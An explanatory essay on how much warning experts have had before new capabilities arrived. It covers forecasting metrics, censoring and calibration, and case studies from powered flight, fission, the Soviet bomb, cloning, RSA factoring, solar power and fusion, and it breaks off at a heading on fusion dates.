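# How much warning experts have had before new capabilities arrived, in AI and other technologies

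## What counts as warning and how it is measured

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques people will invent, when, how well they will work and how fast they will spread. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know early which technologies would matter to its armed forces. In the 1950s and 1960s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began by advising the US Air Force, developed a method for pooling expert judgments, and private companies took up forecasting in earnest soon after. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a forecast succeeds if its users make better decisions than they would have without it.

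One such decision is when to have safeguards ready. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want their methods to work before the systems that need them exist, so they care how much notice experts have given in the past. Measuring that notice means comparing old forecasts with what happened. The comparison is mostly subtraction, but two people can start from the same forecast and get opposite answers.

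### Four dates

F is the year in which someone makes a forecast, and N is the year they predict the capability will arrive. If they give probabilities, N is usually the median, the year by which they see a 50% chance that it will have arrived. A is the arrival date, the year someone first demonstrates the capability. Wide use, W, comes later, often much later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites an estimate by the economists Comin and Mestieri that adoption lags average 44 years across countries and technologies.

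Most confusion comes from mixing up A and W. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, an audit of several hundred old predictions, gives the example of flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Some questions specify which date counts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A respondent who misses that instruction and thinks about when workplaces will adopt the machines will name a later year, which will look too cautious when scored against a laboratory demonstration.

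There are also stages in between. Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates a method (such as a language model) from a product built on it (such as an AI code editor), from early adoption (such as individuals making simple apps), and from the later stage when people adapt what they do to the technology. He warns that tests of a model do not show whether the products are useful. Stages are hard to define in other fields too. Gross et al. (2018), who studied how long energy technologies take to become commercial, found so many competing definitions of the stages that they proposed their own.

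Which date matters depends on the concern. W is more useful for planning for job losses. A is the safer choice for dangerous capabilities, since a single laboratory or user may be enough to cause harm. A is also a fairer test of technical judgment, because W depends on prices, laws and taste. The blog post *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that past futurists judged feasibility fairly well, often expected things too soon, and could rarely tell which working prototypes would sell. The post is weak evidence because it is based on wide reading rather than a count of forecasts, but it shows why a single "accuracy" score can hide quite different skills.

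### Error, ratio and usable warning

With the letters in place, the measures are short:

- forecast horizon = N − F
- real wait = A − F
- error = A − N
- actual-to-forecast ratio = (A − F) / (N − F)

In a hypothetical example, a panel of engineers in 2020 gives a median forecast of 2040 for a robot that can tidy any house, and a laboratory demonstrates one in 2026. The horizon was 20 years and the wait was 6 years. The error is −14 years, negative because the robot came before the forecast date, and the ratio of wait to horizon is 6/20, or 0.3.

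If robots of this sort do not become common in homes until 2045, using W in place of A changes the error to +5 and the ratio to 1.25. The panel's forecast, which was far too late when measured against A, is then slightly too early. It also counts as a success under Mullins's rule, which requires the event to fall within 30% of the horizon on either side of the named date, here between 2034 and 2046.

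The error alone can overstate how much forecasters improve when they revise. If the panel meets again in 2024 and moves its median to 2030, the error shrinks from −14 to −4. But the panel now expected to wait six years and waited two, for a ratio of 0.33, so its forecast has barely improved in proportion. Averaging ratios can also mislead, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If one capability takes half the expected time and another takes double, their ratios average 1.25. That suggests forecasters tend to expect capabilities too soon, even though the two misses are equal and opposite in proportion. The median of many ratios is therefore safer than the average.

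Neither number measures how long anyone had to prepare. Usable warning is the time from when a group begins to take the arrival seriously, by some stated threshold, to A. Suppose the threshold is a 25% chance of arrival within the next five years. If the engineers think the robot is equally likely to arrive in any year in which it has not yet come, a 20-year median implies a chance of about 3.4% a year, or 16% over five years, so they were below the threshold in 2020. By 2024, when the median was only six years off, the five-year chance was 44%. If they first crossed the threshold at that meeting, the usable warning was two years. With a 10% threshold, the same forecasts give a usable warning of six years, because the engineers had already crossed it in 2020.

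A low threshold for what counts as a warning gives longer lead times but also more false alarms. A forecaster who called every technology imminent, for example, would have long lead times. Tornado forecasting shows the same tradeoff. Brooks and Correia (2016) define the lead time of a tornado warning as the time between its issue and the tornado, and list it alongside the false alarm ratio and the share of tornadoes that forecasters detect. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), which covers 1986 to 2016, separates the quality of a warning system from the threshold at which it issues warnings. In 2012 the US weather service shortened the default duration of its warnings and apparently put more weight on avoiding false alarms. False alarms fell, but so did lead time and the share of tornadoes that got a warning.

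The tornado study also reports mean lead time only for tornadoes that had a warning, and separately gives the fraction that had one. Anyone averaging usable warning across technologies has to say whether the average includes arrivals that had none. An arrival that nobody took seriously beforehand had zero usable warning, and leaving it out makes the typical warning look longer than it was.

### What one early arrival can prove

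A median forecast of 2040 means that the capability is judged as likely to arrive before 2040 as after. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, the panel's forecast implied a 19% probability of arrival by 2026. A forecaster who knew the true odds exactly would therefore get a ratio of 0.3 or lower about one time in five.

The early arrival is still some evidence against the first panel's forecast. Suppose a rival panel had put 60% on arrival by 2026, compared with the first panel's 19%. The arrival would then favor the rival by roughly three to one, and a reader who had trusted both panels equally should now put about 76% on the rival having the better model. If the first panel had said 0.1%, the ratio would be 600 to one, and it would be fair to call its forecast refuted. So it matters a great deal whether an expert said "probably not for twenty years" or "impossible", even though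 both may later appear in the same list of errors.

Judging a forecaster properly takes many forecasts and a check of their calibration. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition, by which forecasters are well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other percentage. Long-range forecasts can seldom be checked this way. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most long-range forecasters gave no degree of confidence, or used words such as "likely" that mean very different things to different people.

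A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred wins. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won rather than one in ten, but the forecast is more useful. The Brier score reflects this. It squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Summed over the hundred cardinals, the score is 0.99 for the first forecaster and 0.85 for the second.

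A set of forecasts contains fewer independent tests when the outcomes are correlated. Suppose the engineers had also forecast nine other robot skills, all with a median of 2040, and all ten arrived by 2026. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of this would be about one in 18 million, and the result would discredit the panel. But if one advance in control software made all ten possible, the panel was wrong about only one thing, and the probability is back near 19%. Statisticians express this as an effective number of tests, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between outcomes. With ten milestones and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.8.

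Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting contests, where many questions about a country's politics can depend on who wins a single election. A contestant who assumes one candidate will win is more likely to come first than one who gives honest probabilities. So a person who foresaw ten early AI milestones, or missed all ten, may have made only one bet on the general rate of progress.

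### How the record gets distorted

All of this assumes a fair sample of forecasts, but the best-known predictions are the ones that turned out badly. People still quote eminent scientists who called something impossible a few years before it happened, but they rarely quote those who correctly said that a device was decades away. Muehlhauser complains that believers in long-range forecasting list prescient examples while skeptics list embarrassing misses. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* adds that pulp science fiction was so plentiful and varied that one could find a plausible match for almost any invention. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing the documents first and then scoring every forecast in them. Mullins tried to do this, extracting as many forecasts as possible from each of 16 reports. Hand-picked cases can still show that a surprise of a given size is possible, but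 not how common it is.

Vague wording is another problem, because it can leave unclear when a forecast came true. In 1964 a group of experts predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" at some point between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser notes, that came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. An auditor has to choose a meaning, so Mullins drew up a dictionary in which "soon" means one to five years and "likely" means that the event will happen, and excluded predictions that something "may" happen. Such rules make the scoring consistent, but they also turn hedged opinions into flat predictions, which creates some of the errors that are then counted.

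Forecasts that depend on conditions, especially funding, are similarly hard to judge. If a physicist promises a device in 20 years given a certain budget, and the government provides a tenth of it, the device's absence in year 21 is weak evidence about the physicist's judgment. Conversely, a forecast that assumed steady budgets will look too cautious if investment surges. Mullins excluded forecasts of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable. That rule is defensible for an auditor, though some of the most careful forecasts are conditional.

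Censoring, the gap left by forecasts that nobody can score yet, is the distortion that matters most for AI. Suppose 100 technologies each have a 2020 forecast with a median of 2040, and the forecasters are exactly right about the odds, with the same constant yearly chance as before. If someone measures how far off the forecasts were using only the technologies that have arrived, the result depends on the year in which they do it.

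| Year of scoring | Arrived so far | Came by 2040 | Came after 2040 | Median ratio among arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2040 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2060 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0.68 |
| 2080 | 88 | 50 | 38 | 0.83 |
| After all have arrived | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

These forecasters made no systematic mistake, but they would look far too cautious if we counted only the technologies that had arrived by 2026. All of those arrived earlier than forecast, typically by 17 years. That count leaves out the other 81 technologies, which had not yet arrived.

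Lehmann demonstrated the effect by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Whenever the forecasts were scored before the last deadline had passed, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The effect also appeared in data from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Of 2,018 events with a known outcome in August 2024, only 35 had a deadline still in the future, and they were in the data only because they had already happened. Including those 35 raised the share of events that occurred, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the logic with a visitor from 2035 who already knows whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could know in 2035 that the answer was no.

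The simplest remedy, which Lehmann recommends, is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, including those that events have already settled. For the 100 technologies, that means waiting until 2040, when 50 will have arrived and 50 will not, as the forecasters said. People who must decide sooner can ask for probabilities year by year. The panels gave a 19% chance of arrival by 2026, and 19 of the 100 technologies arrived by then, so a reader who has both numbers can see in 2026 that the forecasts match the outcomes so far.

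Censoring can also hide lateness. Mullins could calculate errors only for events that had occurred, because a forecast that is still unfulfilled after its date has no arrival date to compare with. The worst cases of expecting something too soon therefore count as failures but are left out of the average error. A median can still include them if they clearly belong in the upper half of the list. A 1960 forecast for 1980 that is still unfulfilled in 2026 has a horizon of 20 years and a wait of at least 66, so the ratio of wait to horizon is at least 3.3, which is high enough for most lists.

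## Technologies that came sooner than leading specialists expected

Powered flight, nuclear energy, the Soviet atomic bomb, cloned mammals, the factoring of large numbers and cheap solar power all came earlier than some of the best-informed people of their time expected. These cases were picked because they were surprises, so they don't show how often specialists are wrong, but they do show where the errors come from. The usual retellings also oversimplify the history, because several of the famous forecasts didn't include a date.

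### Powered flight

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, so the ratio of wait to horizon is 0.04. The only evidence for this forecast is Wright's own memory of a private remark, which he recounted seven years later in a self-deprecating story. In public he was more hopeful, though he gave no date. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a talk to engineers in Chicago, Wright (1901) said that others had partly solved the problems of wings and engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had worked out balance and steering.

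In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article published that same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb made the case against manned flight. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He concluded that small machines have the advantage, and that the first successful one would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, inventors would need "some new metal or some new force". Newcomb avoided calling flight impossible and named no year, so no ratio can be computed for him.

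His scaling law is correct, but it only compares machines of the same design and does not determine the size at which flight becomes impossible. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can stay up by flying faster. He wanted a metal sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. Such a sheet would be slightly less dense than aluminum, so the weight was nearly achievable and the stiffness was the obstacle. The Wrights got their stiffness by bracing two cloth-covered wings with wooden struts and wire.

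Some of the evidence against Newcomb dated from 1896, when Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-driven models for more than half a mile. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, Newcomb asked how a pilot could ever land, since speed alone kept the machine up and "Once he stops he falls a dead mass" (reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). By then glider pilots had been landing for years. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute insisted on testing full-sized machines with a person aboard, and described how the operator shifted his weight to keep his balance, making larger movements when landing.

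The Wrights made four powered flights on 17 December 1903. The longest lasted 59 seconds, according to American Heritage, and by October 1905 they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. These flights did not strictly disprove Newcomb's most quoted sentence, because in it he ruled out a practicable machine for flying "long distances". Harry Atwood disproved it in 1911 by flying from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the sentence alongside its account of the flight.

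After his model flights, however, Langley wrote in an article (reprinted by the Library of America, 2013) that the "great universal highway overhead" was soon to open. Mullins reads "soon" as one to five years, which would make Langley's forecast about a year too early for the first flight and much further off for the highway. Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

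### Nuclear fission and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day and head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the full sentence, including the condition that most people leave out, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right on those terms. His colleagues could split lithium by firing protons at it, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, so with protons of one million electron volts they put in roughly six million times the energy they got out.

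Other scientists shared Rutherford's doubts. Niels Bohr said in a January 1936 talk that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of releasing atomic energy seemed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had guessed in 1924 that people would eventually release useful atomic energy, but only after they had traveled to the moon. Rutherford was less sure than his famous remark suggests. Also in January 1936, he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a cheap way to make them in quantity.

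Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany. Walking in London, he realized that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He was right about the mechanism but spent years looking at the wrong elements, including beryllium and indium. He gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant the uranium nucleus had broken in two. This discovery, which proved Szilard right, came more than five years after his idea and within days of his letter to the Admiralty.

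Nuclear fission astonished physicists because four decades of experiments had only knocked small particles off heavy nuclei. Badash and colleagues point out that even the optimists had hoped only to make known reactions more efficient, and that none of them predicted a new kind of reaction.

Leo Szilard described Enrico Fermi's estimate of the chance of a chain reaction in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Around the start of February 1939, Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that research on neutrons from uranium should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

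Retellings make the story starker. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, has Rabi ask Fermi whether chain reactions are "the real deal" and leaves out the dispute over secrecy. Some who argue that AI will have no fire alarm say Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That is equivalent to the ten percent chance he gave it, but he was guessing offhand about a quantity nobody had yet measured, and he was already setting up an experiment to measure it. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March, Fermi's own experiment soon showed them too, and he changed his mind that month. Giving a ten percent chance to something that proves possible is a mild error. Fermi's estimate was also not a forecast of timing, so it has no horizon or ratio.

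Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the moonshine speech and not quite four after the discovery of fission. The closest thing to a dated forecast is the general view among nuclear physicists in 1939, which Badash and colleagues conclude was that the next generation would build a weapon if anyone did. If a generation is 25 years, the first bomb test, in July 1945, gives a ratio of actual to expected time of about 0.26.

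Like Szilard, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau recognized the potential of a neutron chain reaction early. He said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons, "one is all set". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. In 1922 the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had called atomic energy inevitable, but said it might come in the near future or after a century. That range included the actual date but was too wide for anyone to plan around.

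Rutherford and Otto Frisch both mistakenly argued that a nuclear reaction was impossible because it would already have happened in nature. Rutherford reassured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, reasoned in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction because uranium deposits still existed. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a deposit in Gabon had run as a natural reactor some two billion years ago.

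### The Soviet atomic bomb

After 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, but American officials' estimates of how long a second country would need to build one ranged widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science for the US government, thought in the autumn of 1944 that the Soviet Union could build one in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, said twenty. Both figures appear in the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. In September 1945 the acting Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, told President Truman in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs* that the best-qualified experts estimated four to twenty years.

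The job of forecasting then passed to the Central Intelligence Agency and its forerunner. Steury (2005) traces their estimates in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953. In a memorandum that month, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the agency told Truman that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950. It repeated this projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

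| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Bomb expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | In 3 or 4 years | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | In 20 years | 0.2 |
| Experts cited to Truman | September 1945 | In 4 to 20 years | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 0.55 at the midpoint |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 | 0.23 |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | By January 1951 | 0.45 |
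| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 | 0.004 |

These forecasts got worse as the event got closer, whereas forecasts usually improve. In the table, only Bush and Conant expected the bomb too soon, and they made their estimate before anyone had tested a bomb.

The analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys had found little high-grade ore there, and the United States and Britain were buying up the supply elsewhere. But from late 1946 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of the metal. In June 1947 the analysts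 noted that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that such a project could not exist because the known ore reserves could not support it. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had not confirmed.

The dates suggest that the American project was a good timetable for the Soviet one, though Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The Americans had taken two years and seven months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the reactor stage, added the American interval, and arrived at January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives August 1949, the month of the test. The analysts' starting date was about five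 months late, and because of the ore surveys, they put their best guess another three years after the earliest possible date.

American analysts thought their estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb program were cautious. According to a State Department note attached to the joint estimate of July 1949, military planners used these estimates and put a premium on being safe, so they assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably fast. The note also cites evidence that the Soviets had finished what looked like a plutonium extraction plant.

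Afterwards the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". The committee's chairman answered by reading out the mid-1953 date (Burr 2009). Hillenkoetter was measuring from the earliest possible date, which was ten months off, and the chairman from the most probable one, which was nearly four years off. Forecasters who publish both an earliest and a most probable date can later claim to have been nearly right, so a fair score has to use the date they called most likely.

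### Cloning a mammal

Biologists had cloned frogs for decades by moving the nucleus of one cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed or destroyed. In 1981 two researchers claimed to have cloned mice this way, but others could not repeat it. James McGrath and Davor Solter, at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, carefully tested the method by replacing the nuclear material in fertilized mouse eggs with nuclei from other embryos. Nuclei from other one-cell embryos worked well, a few from two-cell embryos worked, and those from later stages failed. In *Science* in 1984 they wrote that the results suggested cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

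McGrath and Solter's data were sound, but their conclusion held for only two years. In 1986 Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, reported live lambs from the nuclei of eight-cell sheep embryos. He had used unfertilized eggs, which keep the factors that reset a donor nucleus. McGrath and Solter had used fertilized eggs, and had probably discarded most of those factors with the material they removed.

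Willadsen's lambs were cloned from embryo cells, and many biologists continued to think that a cell from an adult animal was too specialized to develop into a new animal. At the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut starved the donor cells to stop them dividing before the transfer. Their sheep Dolly, born on 5 July 1996, was cloned from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe and was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. A cloned mouse followed in 1997.

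McGrath and Solter called cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer impossible 12 years before Dolly and 13 years before an adult mouse, the species they had worked on, was cloned. Their forecast gave no date, but if "impossible" means never, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is zero, and it would have been zero however late cloning had arrived. Willadsen did foresee mammal cloning, but he had a working method rather than a better prediction.

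### Factoring large numbers

Much internet encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to make them. In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced the RSA encryption system to readers of *Scientific American* and printed a message encrypted using a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day.

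Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994. About 600 volunteers had contributed time on some 1,600 machines over eight months. Rivest's 40 quadrillion years was an estimate of computing time on 1977 equipment, not of the date on which somebody would succeed, so comparing it with the 17 years that passed is meaningless.

The famous figure was far too high even as an estimate of computing time, but nobody had checked it against the inventors' 1978 paper. In that paper, Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman gave a formula for the number of steps needed to factor a number and assumed a computer that took a million steps a second. They estimated 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit number, which is a ten-millionth of the famous figure for the much smaller RSA-129. For RSA-129, the same formula gives about 20,000 years. Split among 1,600 machines,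 that is about 12 years, before any allowance for faster processors or for the quadratic sieve, a better method that Carl Pomerance devised in 1981.

RSA's inventors were also more cautious than the magazine column suggested, recommending 200-digit numbers to leave a margin for future developments. That margin lasted until 2005, when a German team factored a 200-digit RSA challenge number.

The trend since then has been fairly regular. In 2000 Richard Brent, an Australian computer scientist, fitted a line to past factoring records. The line reached 768 bits in 2010 and 1024 bits in 2018. (RSA-129 has 426 bits.) Researchers factored a 768-bit number in December 2009, for a ratio close to 1, but progress then fell behind the line. By early 2020 the public record for an RSA challenge number was 829 bits, and it stayed there for six and a half years.

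The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. According to PostQuantum.com's "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260", Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. By the standard formula for the best current method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number, the record before September.

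The 896-bit result would have surprised anyone who expected the six-year standstill to continue. But it came about 12 years later than Brent's line predicted, and his 1024-bit forecast was still unfulfilled, with a ratio of at least 1.4. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now within reach of many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors. By the formula, factoring a 1024-bit key takes about thirty times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The gains came from better engineering of a known algorithm, unlike the mathematical weaknesses in some current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

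### Solar power

Solar panels have worked since the 1950s, so forecasts about them concern how widely they will be used. In 2010, the central scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* had the world reaching 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015, as Metayer, Breyer and Fell noted in an audit of the agency's projections that year. It took a little over four years instead of the projected 14, a ratio of actual to projected time of 0.3.

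The agency made the same mistake in edition after edition, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its projections of yearly installations against the actual figures, and the projections appear as nearly flat lines branching off a steeply rising curve. In each new edition, the agency started from the higher level reached by then and assumed that growth would more or less stop.

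The agency defends these as scenarios, which work out what happens if governments keep to the policies they have adopted or announced. This defense is partly fair, since governments did add subsidies, but it does not explain why the agency and others were so wrong about cost. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

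The information needed for a better forecast was public. Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels had dropped by roughly a fifth with every doubling of the total ever produced. Greenpeace and a renewable energy trade group published scenarios that assumed fast growth would continue, and these were much closer to what happened than the agency's. But Greenpeace wanted solar power to succeed, which gave forecasters a reason to discount what it published.

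### Where the errors came from

Newcomb, Rutherford, and McGrath and Solter all started from a correct law or measurement and applied it to designs that nobody had tried. Further work along the same lines would only have made them more confident, as it did Bohr. The outlook changed only after a result from a different setup. The remaining wait, four years from fission to a reactor and ten from Willadsen's report to Dolly, was mostly engineering. For most people who followed the field, those years were nearly all the warning they had.

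The CIA needed facts about the hidden Soviet bomb program, not a new theory, and when it got a few, it trusted the geological surveys more. Secrecy can also hide the fact that a capability has arrived. The Wrights did not fly between October 1905 and 1908, and they remained unknown to the press and the public. The Soviet government did not announce its atomic test, and Washington found out because an Air Force weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific. U.S. officials had set up that detection system, which was running routinely by the spring of 1949, while their own analysts were telling them that the bomb was probably four years away.

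Anyone could have plotted the solar figures, so the warning could have been as long as the trend. Factoring is harder to classify. The formula and the history of records were also public, and Brent's line worked well for a decade, but the forecasters of 1977 had not accounted for hundreds of strangers lending their computers to the job. In 2026, coding agents put idle machines to work.

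## Technologies that stayed years away for decades

Fusion power, driverless cars and machines as capable as people have all taken longer than predicted. These cases are as hand-picked as the early arrivals, because a technology becomes known for being late only after it has missed several predicted dates.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The easiest fuel to fuse, a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen, must reach about 100 million degrees. Physicists either hold a thin, hot gas in magnetic fields, often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a small pellet of fuel with lasers.

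In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first international conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that people would master fusion within 20 years. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he meant useful electric power by 1975 and insisted that this estimate was conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project, barring an unforeseen breakthrough. Unlike most later forecasters, Bhabha kept to his date. When a questioner at the next conference asked how long it would take now, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems.

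How wrong he was depends on the exact wording of his prediction. Gateway House quotes him as predicting that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", and those words do not mention electricity.

| What counts as arrival | Date | Ratio of actual to forecast wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any controlled fusion in a laboratory | 1958 | 0.15 |
| A magnetic machine yields over half the power used to heat its fuel | 1997 | 2.1 |
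| A pellet yields more energy than the lasers delivered | December 2022 | 3.4 |
| Electricity for the grid | Not by December 2026 | At least 3.6 |

The first row is unfair to the critics, because Bhabha also said that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever, and a brief burst of neutrons in 1958 did not solve them. The third row is the ignition result at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules to a pellet that gave off 3.15.

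No magnetic fusion machine has ever produced more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel, according to Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*. JET, a European tokamak in England, set the record in 1997 at 63% of the heating energy. Even a machine that broke even in this sense would be far from a power plant. The Belfer Center calculated that a fusion experiment producing 11.6 megawatts would yield about 7 megawatts of electricity but needed 500 to run, about 70 times as much.

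### Was it the money?

Fusion researchers often say that their forecasts assumed budgets that governments never provided. The best document for testing this is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which described five levels of effort and gave target dates for a demonstration reactor at all but the lowest. The highest level, a crash program, aimed for about 1990, the middle level for 1998 and the second-lowest for about 2005. At the lowest level, research would continue with arbitrary funding, and a practical system "might never be built". The three levels between the highest and lowest would each have cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, so choosing a slower one would not have saved money.

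*History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*, a 2021 paper, uses this plan to argue that lack of money was one of the main reasons fusion failed. The budget record supports much of the argument. In 1978 dollars, the yearly appropriations listed in Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000) add up to about $4.5 billion for 1978 through 1998, which is 29% of what the middle path required. Until 1984 Congress spent 87% of what the slowest dated path called for, but by 1990 the yearly budget was only 28% of that path's. The plan's dates for a reactor, 1998 and 2005, depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so they cannot count as ordinary failed predictions.

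But funding does not fully explain the delays. Between 1972 and 1977 the fusion budget grew more than sixfold after inflation, yet in 1974 officials pushed the target date for a demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. Congress also paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in Princeton, which researchers hoped would break even in the 1980s. It ran until 1997 and never broke even.

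The planners knew that physics could change their dates. On the middle path, with about the same effort, they expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if early results were good and in 2005 if they were poor. Their defenders now assume that fusion needed far more money. *History of Prime Movers* suggests that at least $30 billion a year from 1980 would probably have brought fusion power by the turn of the century. Over 20 years, that is roughly ten times the total in the 1976 plan, even after adjusting for inflation. If that much was necessary, the planners badly underestimated the cost, and the planned $15 billion would not have produced a reactor on time.

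In September 1979, Congress's auditors warned that fusion "should not be looked to" for solving the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979). The warning was right, but it is rarely quoted.

### Where the fusion dates stand in 2026

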